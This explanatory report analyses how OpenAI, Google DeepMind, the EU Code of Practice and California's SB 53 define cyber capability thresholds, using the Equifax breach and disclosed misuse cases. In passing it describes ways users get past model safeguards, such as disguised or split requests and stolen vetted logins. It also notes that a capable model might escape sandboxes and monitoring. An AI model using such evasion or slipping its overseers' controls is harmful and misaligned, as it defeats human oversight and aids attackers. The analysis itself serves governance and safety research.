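# Cyber capability thresholds for AI models and what disclosed misuse cases say about them

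## What a cyber capability threshold is and what a misuse report is

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of hacking ability at which an AI model's developer, or a rule binding the developer, requires a defined response, such as tighter access to the model or better protection against its theft. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in late 2023, in documents usually called frontier AI frameworks. These documents set similar levels for help with biological and chemical weapons. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had a framework by June 2025, according to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

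A misuse report is a public account, usually by the model's developer, of a malicious actor's use of an AI system. Developers write thresholds before they release a model and misuse reports after someone has misused one. A report may not settle whether the model has passed a threshold. That depends on what happens in an attack and which part of it the model did. The parts are easiest to see in an attack from before the present generation of AI.

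### An ordinary intrusion

In 2017, intruders broke into Equifax, an American credit bureau, and compromised the data of 148 million people, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018).

The Equifax attack began with reconnaissance, the search for a way in. On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a software framework for building web applications. Two days later unidentified individuals scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it, according to an excerpt SecureWorld published from an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. This kind of scanning takes little effort. Reconnaissance takes a lot of work when the attacker wants one particular organisation and has to learn who works there, what software it runs and which machines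 matter.

Initial access came next. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. The Struts vulnerability let an outsider run commands on the server. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) says that the Apache Software Foundation had already issued a patch, but Equifax had not applied it to ACIS, a system that dated from the 1970s. On 13 May the attackers got in and installed web shells, which are backdoors that give remote control through a web server.

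The hard part of this step is usually finding a flaw and then writing an exploit that works reliably. Equifax's attackers did not have to find a flaw because they used one that was already public, which security people call an n-day. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, and finding one can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists several competing senses of the term, one of which includes any flaw that becomes public before a fix exists, whether or not the vendor knew of it. So two developers who both promise to act when a model "finds zero-days" may mean different things.

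The intruders then stole credentials from an unencrypted file of usernames and passwords they found on the network. In a better-run network, this step means cracking scrambled passwords or extracting passwords from a machine's memory. The working logins let them begin lateral movement, the spread from the first machine to others. They reached 48 unrelated databases by the House committee's count. Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018) gives the GAO's count as 51. Lateral movement is difficult because the attacker has to map an unfamiliar network without setting off an alarm.

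The last step is theft or damage. Over 76 days, the attackers sent about 9,000 queries to Equifax's databases and stole the data they found. Equifax had a system for inspecting network traffic, but it had been broken for ten months before staff noticed, as Fortune (2018) reported from the GAO's findings.

Equifax was not a hardened target. The term means a system protected by current good practice, with its software patched, its passwords encrypted and its monitoring switched on. It appears in several published thresholds, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says there is limited consensus on what counts as "best practice" in security. Breaking into a well-run bank is much harder than breaking into Equifax was in 2017, and many real victims are more like Equifax. Exploits were still the most common way in during 2025, accounting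 for 32% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases.

### Where the effort goes

Analysts have two standard ways to record such a story. The older one, the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven ordered phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious tool), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives" (the theft or damage itself). The other is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American research organisation MITRE started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes tactics, the attacker's reasons for an action, from techniques, the ways of doing it. For example, the Equifax intruders' aim of getting passwords falls under the tactic "credential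 access", and searching files for passwords is one technique for achieving it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks in the October 2026 version.

MITRE compiles ATT&CK mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, so it is a record of what attackers have done. It does not rate techniques by difficulty, and an attack that used twenty techniques may have been easier than one that needed three.

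Estimates of how difficult an attack is have to come from people who do the work. Rodriguez and colleagues took thirteen high-impact attacks, including the Equifax breach, and asked ten offensive security experts at Google what each phase would cost to repeat if a median expert at the company did it without AI. They converted days of labour to money at a salary of $500,000 a year and labelled any phase that took at least a tenth of the total a bottleneck. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven cases and averaged 19%, while installation averaged only 3%. In the large data breaches, the effort was spread more evenly across the phases.

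These figures are rough because all the experts worked for one company, each attack had at most two estimators, and a single case (the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020) raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The ranking is still useful because a model that takes over weaponization, which has often been the largest single expense, saves an attacker far more than one that speeds up a cheap phase.

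### Capability, uplift, safeguards and harm

People who call a model dangerous can easily confuse four things: what the model can do, what it adds to a given attacker's abilities, what its safeguards let through, and what harm follows. A hypothetical case shows how they differ.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on flaws like the one in Struts. The model writes a working exploit nine times in ten when given the public description of a flaw and a copy of the software. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and lifts the refusal only for a few hundred security firms whose identities it has checked.

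The nine in ten is the model's capability. To measure it properly, the developer has to test the model with its refusals removed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

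Uplift is what a person can do with the model beyond what the same person could do with other available tools. It depends on the user as well as the model, so the invented model has no single uplift value. The model gives a criminal who cannot program something he could not otherwise get, while it saves an intelligence service with its own exploit writers some days of work. If a good exploit for that flaw is already free to download, neither gains much. Rodriguez and colleagues also separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. An attacker may get a lot of throughput uplift without any capability uplift.

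Safeguards determine how much of the ability reaches people who would abuse it. OpenAI names three kinds of protection against malicious users: refusals that hold up against attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches abusers before they do harm on an unacceptable scale, and access limited to users it has reason to trust. Someone might get past these by disguising a request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or stealing the login of a vetted firm. The developer has to measure how often that works separately from the nine in ten, using different tests.

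Harm depends on all of this and on many things unrelated to the model. A person who gets past the model's refusals and obtains an exploit has only one part of the attack chain. The exploit fails if the target has already installed the patch. If the target hasn't, the attacker still has to find credentials, move through the network and take the data out undetected.

If the developer then removes the refusals and opens the model to everyone, its capability stays at nine in ten, but expected harm may rise steeply. A threshold that reads "writes working exploits for known flaws" classifies the model the same way before and after this change, so it cannot be a measure of harm. Harm can also occur without this capability. A model that could not write an exploit at all might still draft thousands of convincing fraudulent emails, and people would lose money to them without any cyber threshold being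 met.

A model's capability also includes its autonomy, the share of an operation that it carries out without human direction. The invented model has little autonomy, since it only supplies code and a person does the rest. A model that needed only the instruction "get the customer records of this company" would supply the skill for every step, and its operator could run copies of it against many companies at once. The Frontier Model Forum finds that cyber thresholds are typically based on two ideas, significant help for people with limited expertise and attacks that a system executes from start to finish on its own.

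### What a threshold does

Because the underlying concern is harm, a threshold could instead be based on risk, stating what level of expected harm is unacceptable, as regulators do in some older industries. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), this is harder for AI mainly because there is little historical data and the failures may be of kinds nobody has seen. Developers can test a model's abilities before release, at least roughly. OpenAI adds that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but that where a risk is new, a developer may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

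A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer takes on additional duties. In the scheme that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first decides whether the model has the ability. If it does, the developer must put safeguards in place and then decide whether the model, with those safeguards, is fit to release or to train further. The Forum says that having the ability does not guarantee a harmful outcome, but that the model may need closer assessment and stronger protection. OpenAI, for instance, requires safeguards before release at its High level and during development at its Critical level.

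One common duty is to restrict access, as in the invented case. Another is to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, train it to stop refusing requests, and work without the developer watching. The safeguards are then largely gone, and ability turns into uplift much more directly. The same is true for anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has chosen to publish.

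Ability and uplift are harder to separate in the threshold texts than in the invented case. Many of the texts define an ability by the help it gives, using terms such as "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about what those terms require. Developers also need a baseline to measure uplift against, which can be either the tools of a past year or whatever is available now. Using current tools reflects the real situation more closely, but it allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds only a little to the last and the total becomes large without any one model crossing the threshold.

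### What a misuse report observes

Developers write most misuse reports because they hold the evidence. When an attacker uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can see the account, the requests and the answers. Google's threat intelligence group has catalogued many attempts at such misuse, and Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 of them when they chose which types of attack to test models on. MITRE adds published cases to ATT&CK. For example, its entry for the September 2025 campaign by a group known as GTG-1002 describes, technique by technique, what the operators did with Anthropic's Claude Code.

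Of the four things, a misuse report gives the most direct evidence about safeguards, because it shows whether the model helped when a user asked for help with an attack. Its evidence about capability is partial. The model could evidently do whatever it did in the case, but the attacker was not running a test and may have asked for much less than the model could do. The developer can see harm only to the extent that it appears in the session or victims come forward. A report gives the least evidence about uplift, which depends on what the same attacker would have achieved without the model.

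Firms that clean up after intrusions work from the victim's side, so they see harm much better, but they often cannot tell which tools the intruder used on his own computer. Google's Mandiant investigators wrote that they did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. That is a judgement about harm in one year's caseload, and it could be correct whether that year's models were weak or were strong and well guarded.

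A developer that announces that intruders used its model against a dozen companies has primarily disclosed that its safeguards failed and that some harm resulted. Its threshold, however, concerns what the model is able to do. What can we learn about a model's capability level from a disclosed attack that used it?

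## The thresholds that AI developers have written

We can learn about a model's capability level from a disclosed attack only if the model did what the level's definition describes during that attack. AI companies write these definitions themselves and revise them often. OpenAI's first definitions were mainly about how skilled a model is against difficult targets, while Google DeepMind's were about amateurs gaining experts' abilities and about poorly defended organisations that a machine could attack in bulk.

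### OpenAI's four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) set four levels of cyber risk: low, medium, high and critical. A model was rated low if it helped only with work that involves no programming, such as translation, and could not meaningfully carry out any part of an attack. It was rated medium if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, such as turning a known exploit into an attack or staying undetected inside a network, for example by saving them more than "2x" the time. OpenAI reasoned that people learn to execute attacks mostly by experience, so a model that speeds up professionals leads to more or better attacks.

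A model could reach the high threshold by finding and demonstrating "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help, or by carrying out a whole operation of that kind when given a detailed strategy. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. Flaws that attackers can already buy cheaply did not count, because a model that finds them removes no real obstacle.

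Critical also had two branches. In the first, the model builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels, across all software projects" without human help. In the second, the model starts from nothing more than a broad goal, then works out and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets. If the first branch is read literally, nobody could ever show that a model had met it, because that would require testing the model on every software project in existence.

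OpenAI gave each model two grades, one before its safeguards and one after, by running the same tests on different versions of the model. It could release the model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. The grade before safeguards determined how closely OpenAI guarded the weights.

### The rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium capability levels from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, explaining that they had played no part in running the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the two remaining levels, High and Critical, to specific commitments. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or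 hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework therefore no longer has a level below High for a model that only makes skilled attackers twice as fast.

OpenAI now classifies a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole operations, "end-to-end", against targets that are "reasonably hardened". It can also do it by automating both the "discovery and exploitation" of vulnerabilities that are "operationally relevant".

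Most of OpenAI's changes since 2023 make the High threshold easier to reach. The flaws no longer have to be of high value, only relevant to a real operation, and a low-value flaw in a common mail server would surely qualify. The targets, which were "hardened" in 2023, are now "reasonably hardened". One change makes High harder to reach, because a model that only had to demonstrate an exploit in 2023 must now also automate the exploitation. OpenAI also removed the phrase about a detailed strategy, and it is unclear whether a model that needs a human to write its plan is automating an operation "end-to-end".

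The two routes to High follow the words "including by", so they are examples. On a literal reading, a model that removed bottlenecks in another way could also be High.

OpenAI changed the Critical threshold less. The model must now find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which a tester could at least try to establish, instead of in "all software projects", as in the 2023 text. OpenAI's explanation beside the definition still refers to exploits for "all software", apparently a leftover from 2023. The wording of the branch about novel strategies is unchanged.

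### What High and Critical oblige OpenAI to do

At High, OpenAI must protect the model's weights to a stated standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model to the public. Before its own staff use the model on a large scale, it must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. This is because a High model able to work alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code) and monitoring, and OpenAI would then lose its means of tracking every other risk. A fourth duty, to contribute to better cyberdefence, has no stated minimum.

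If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework does not specify what safeguards would be sufficient at that level. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified a standard, and in April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

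In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the April 2025 definition and listed stricter controls, including isolated testing environments and stronger protection of the weights. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls, but did not announce a halt to all work on the model. The new controls were arguably the missing standard, since the clause requires OpenAI only to have "specified" one, not to publish it first. But readers of the 2025 text arguably would not have expected that standard to be a list of steps drawn up within a day of the finding.

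OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but scores alone don't determine the level. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, reviews the case and makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment". The group can ask for deeper study, including work by outside experts. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision and can do so without the group. The company's board of directors may reverse that decision.

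The safeguards required at a given level can also change, so a model's High rating does not establish exactly which safeguards the model has. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

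### Later descriptions of the same levels

OpenAI has since described High in different words. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) uses the term for models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits" for well-defended systems, and also for models that give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

The exploits in this description are harder than "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and come close to the Critical level. But the description also includes help with intrusions, which is easier than automating them because a model can assist a human team without automating anything. A reader checking whether a model is High would get different answers from the framework and from the company's explanation of it.

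OpenAI published a further version in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document sorts cyber ability into three tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat High and Critical. Tier 2 adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", whereas High does not specify an attacker.

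OpenAI's lowest tier, Tier 1, covers models that offer no more than public resources do and models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns that affect several organisations. A model reported to have helped hack a dozen companies by familiar methods could therefore be in Tier 1.

The scale of harm also differs. The compliance document concerns risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The two documents therefore use nearly the same description of ability for amounts of harm that differ more than a hundredfold in dollar terms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each threshold marks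 the point where a particular amount of harm becomes likely.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates back to 2023. Half of the definition of the Critical cyber level dates from then, but the definition of High does not. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because risks now arise while it trains and tests models as well as after release. The post does not redefine either level.

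The April 2025 wording appears to have still been in use in November 2026, when OpenAI rated its security model GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The definition given in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* matches the 2025 clause on zero-days, including its "many" well-protected critical systems. The procedure around the levels had changed, however. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from the same month, describes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) and a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

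### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind (2024) set two cyber levels in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, called Critical Capability Levels, which are unrelated to OpenAI's Critical level. A model reached the cyber autonomy level if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers choose whichever victims are easy to attack. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but was concerned that automation would make them much cheaper and more numerous.

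A model reached the cyber enablement level if it was capable of "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure. These attacks take expertise at many stages, and a model that wrote the code and explained the plan might help an amateur complete the difficult ones. Neither this level nor the autonomy level required the model to find a zero-day or invent a technique. OpenAI's 2023 text had no equivalent of the autonomy level, because its higher levels all involved hardened targets.

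Google DeepMind planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model reached a capability level. If a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take additional measures such as more precise tests.

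The company has revised the document three times since, most recently in April 2026. After the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company derives each critical level by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of abilities a model needs to follow one. Cyber risk now covers help with developing and preparing an attack as well as executing it.

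Version 3.1 also introduces "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for loss of human control over AI. It has not set one for cyber, though it may add more levels later. A model that could cause significant but not severe cyber harm therefore reaches no cyber level, and under the framework, a model that reaches no level counts as an acceptable risk. Google's other safety practices may still apply to such a model.

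The duties have changed as well. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before it releases a model outside the company. This duty does not cover internal use or further development, but the company must secure the model's weights for both. OpenAI's duties at its High and Critical thresholds extend further inside the company than Google DeepMind's do.

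Google DeepMind says it will judge the risk that remains after safeguards by considering factors including what other public models can do and "the historical incidence and severity of related events". Records of past misuse can thus affect whether it releases a model that has already reached a capability level. The company may also use its monitoring of released models to assess their abilities, but it describes tests of specific threats as the central evidence.

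### The levels side by side

The table compares OpenAI's levels with Google DeepMind's two original cyber levels. "None stated" means that the company gives nothing specific to cyber.

| Level | Attacker assumed | Target | Autonomy | Novelty | Scale of harm | Baseline for comparison | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high (2023) | Many skill levels | Hardened | Finds exploits unaided, or runs an operation from a detailed strategy | Possible, not required | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or death or severe harm to many | None stated | No release until safeguards lower the grade to medium |
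| OpenAI, critical (2023) | Anyone acting alone | All software, or hardened targets | Full | Zero-days or novel strategies | As above | None stated | No further development until safeguards lower the grade to high |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | None stated | Reasonably hardened, or anything with a relevant flaw | Automates an operation, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Not required for operations, unclear for flaws | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Existing" bottlenecks | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use; secured weights |
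| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Anyone acting alone | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Full | Zero-days or novel strategies | As above | None stated | Safeguards during development; halt until a standard exists |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 (2026) | Small organisations | As for High | As for High | Among the examples | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Existing" bottlenecks | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
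| Google DeepMind, autonomy (2024) | None stated | Weakly defended organisations | Full | Not required | No figure | None stated | Response plan; a hold or extra measures if safeguards are late |
| Google DeepMind, enablement (2024) | Amateur | High-impact, such as national infrastructure | Not required | Not required | "Severe", no figure | None stated | As above |

The baseline column has the fewest entries. In its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The cyber thresholds contain no such date. Otherwise, 2021 appears only as an example in OpenAI's general test for which risks to track, which requires that existing tools could not already produce the harm. If the "existing" bottlenecks in the High cyber threshold are those of 2021, a model might reach High by doing what other companies' models already do. If they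 are today's bottlenecks, the threshold is open to risk creep.

### One model at several levels

Suppose an AI developer trains a model that can, without help, find unknown flaws in common office software and website plug-ins and write exploits that work on up-to-date copies. The model fails to navigate a company's network after breaking in, so a person has to run the rest of the intrusion.

Under OpenAI's 2023 text, this model is probably medium, because it saves skilled attackers considerable time but such flaws are not the scarce, high-value kind. Under the April 2025 text, it is High, because it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is not Critical unless it can do the same to many hardened critical systems. Under the December 2025 description, the High rating is doubtful, because an exploit that works only when someone opens a document is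 not a remote exploit against a well-defended system.

The compliance document is also unclear on this. The model seems to fit the description of Tier 2, but OpenAI's examples for that tier include running stealthy or aggressive campaigns, which this model cannot do. It belongs in Tier 2 only if those examples are illustrations rather than requirements, and otherwise in Tier 1.

The model that OpenAI could not release without strong safeguards falls short of Google DeepMind's original autonomy level, from 2024, because it cannot complete an attack. It probably falls short of the original enablement level too, since an amateur with a good exploit would still not know what to do inside a power company's network.

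A model with the opposite abilities might find no new flaws but carry out whole attacks on small firms, scanning for known flaws, breaking into systems that have not been updated, and stealing customer records. It would reach Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level. It is hard to place at OpenAI's High level because the victims are not "reasonably hardened", and it would fall far short of Critical. A report of AI-run thefts from poorly defended firms would therefore be strong evidence about the Google DeepMind level but weak evidence about either of OpenAI's.

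### Where the wording leaves room

Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because the companies were worried about different things, but some comes from undefined terms. OpenAI does not say how many critical systems count as "many". One tester might accept three if they were a power grid, a bank's payment system and a hospital network, while another might want dozens. OpenAI also does not say how "hardened" differs from "reasonably hardened", although the difference helps to separate Critical from High. A network with every update installed but nobody watching the alarms could fit either description.

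"Discovery" is also ambiguous. It can mean finding a flaw that nobody knew about, or finding that a particular company has not fixed a known flaw. The Equifax intruders did the second with a simple scan, so under that meaning a fairly modest model could qualify as High.

The word "novel" matters most for interpreting misuse reports. OpenAI's examples of novel operations are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines. If a model broke into a hardened target on its own, using only techniques long listed in MITRE's catalogue, the attack would not, on a strict reading, meet the part of the Critical threshold that covers novel strategies. On a looser reading, the way the model combined those techniques might count as novel.

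The word "severe" is also a problem in Google DeepMind's framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a qualitative review, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, found that the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the company does not explain. The reviewer welcomed the new tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but criticised the governance section for omitting who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted firmer commitments on outside review, and pointed to Anthropic, which has promised external review of its published Risk Reports under certain conditions.

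Critics have complained that OpenAI's thresholds are too high as well as too vague. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the 2023 document but thought its critical levels were too high, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and warned that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. After the 2025 rewrite, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the cyber High level "pretty vague" and Critical "extremely high". Its author worried that models might help human attackers enormously before the models could automate anything, and that the High threshold would miss this.

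The worry about automation is reasonable, but the words "including by" let OpenAI classify a model that only assists as High, and its December 2025 description covers such models. The complaint that the Critical threshold is too high looks weaker than it did, since OpenAI could not rule out Critical for one of its models about sixteen months after it wrote the current definition. The threshold could still be too high, because a model could do a great deal of damage before reaching it.

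The companies have a case for wording their thresholds loosely. OpenAI described its 2023 thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them as research advanced. A precise threshold, such as success on 40 named systems, would go out of date quickly, and a developer could train a model to stay just below it. Google DeepMind argues that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also says it cannot always choose the right safeguards for future models in advance.

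Loose wording can make a company more cautious. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It notes that a model that fails some of its tests is probably below the threshold, but passing them does not show that a model has reached it. A rigid definition might have required the company to wait for proof.

But the same looseness would also let a company decide the other way, and outsiders would have little basis for challenging it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each kind of risk, but its published definition of High specifies neither an attacker nor the stages of an attack. It could publish a few worked examples, such as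 a sample network that it considers reasonably hardened, and still judge the cases in between for itself. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning when it releases a major model, though it may redact or summarise it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses less concern about cyber misuse than about some other risks, at least where a company keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. It says that small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before anything large does. If that is right, an imprecise threshold matters less, because misuse cases would give a warning in time. But the company would have to notice the misuse and recognise how serious it is, and the argument offers little reassurance once someone has stolen the weights.

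## The thresholds in law and government practice

The European Union and California have defined the harms they want to prevent and the duties of developers, but not what counts as a hardened target or a severe attack. They leave each developer to decide how much hacking ability brings a model close to those harms. Their rules still matter for company thresholds because a regulator can hold a company to what it has written.

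### Cyber offence in the European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies may show they comply with the Act in other ways. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, start a year later.

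The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines this risk as "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact attackers can achieve. A model can therefore pose this risk by helping people carry out attacks, even if it carries out none on its own.

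The chapter does not specify how far the barriers must fall for the change to count as significant. Each signatory must decide that by setting "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". Signatories may use different criteria for some other risks, but not for cyber offence. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. If the model also belongs in Tier 3, the highest tier in the company's compliance document, then under that last condition OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier, for abilities beyond Critical, to follow the Code.

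Once the signatory has tiers, it judges whether the model's risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

The Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework. Before a model goes on the market, the Office also receives a report with the test results, the reasons for proceeding, and at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. The Office can therefore check a developer's reasoning far more closely than the public can, although it starts from tiers the developer defined.

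The Code is much more exact about attackers who might steal a model than about cyber offence. Signatories must protect their models against several kinds of attacker, including outside groups "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity", with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code could have defined cyber offence just as precisely, for instance as the risk from a model that lets a novice do what such a team can do. It may be less exact here because the science is unsettled. The chapter calls finding the best methods for making models safe "an evolving challenge", and a fixed threshold in an official code is slow to change.

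The Code also requires signatories to take account of serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, when they identify and estimate risks. If such an event suggests that the risks of one of their own models are no longer acceptable, they must reassess their framework. A company may therefore have to review its thresholds after an attack that used a competitor's model.

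### California's test of autonomy

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done one of three things: given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention,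 or supervision".

Expert help from a model is enough where the harm comes from a weapon of mass destruction, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out itself. Suppose the Equifax intruders had used a model to find the unpatched server, write the exploit and plan the route through the network. If people had chosen the target and supervised the work, the theft would fall outside the cyberattack clause, however large the losses. Under the EU Code, the same model could pose a systemic risk because it made a large attack easier for people to carry out.

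The Act does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear how it applies to many realistic cases. An operator might type one instruction, approve two steps over the next six hours and otherwise leave the model alone. A prosecutor could call that an attack without meaningful supervision, and the developer's lawyers could reply that a person approved the decisive steps.

The $1 billion figure is also difficult to apply to hacking. It covers intangible property but not a fall in the victim's share price. It applies to a single incident. A campaign that cost a hundred firms $20 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but each break-in would be far below the limit if a court treated it separately.

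SB 53 contains a kind of baseline that most company cyber thresholds lack. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too, which guards against risk creep. But the baseline helps little in deciding cyber cases, because it applies to information and the cyberattack clause is about what a model does.

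The developer has to turn all of this into a capability threshold. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying models with potentially catastrophic abilities. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A company could therefore set an undemanding threshold and still comply.

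The Act adds a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of such a failure. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing certain risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

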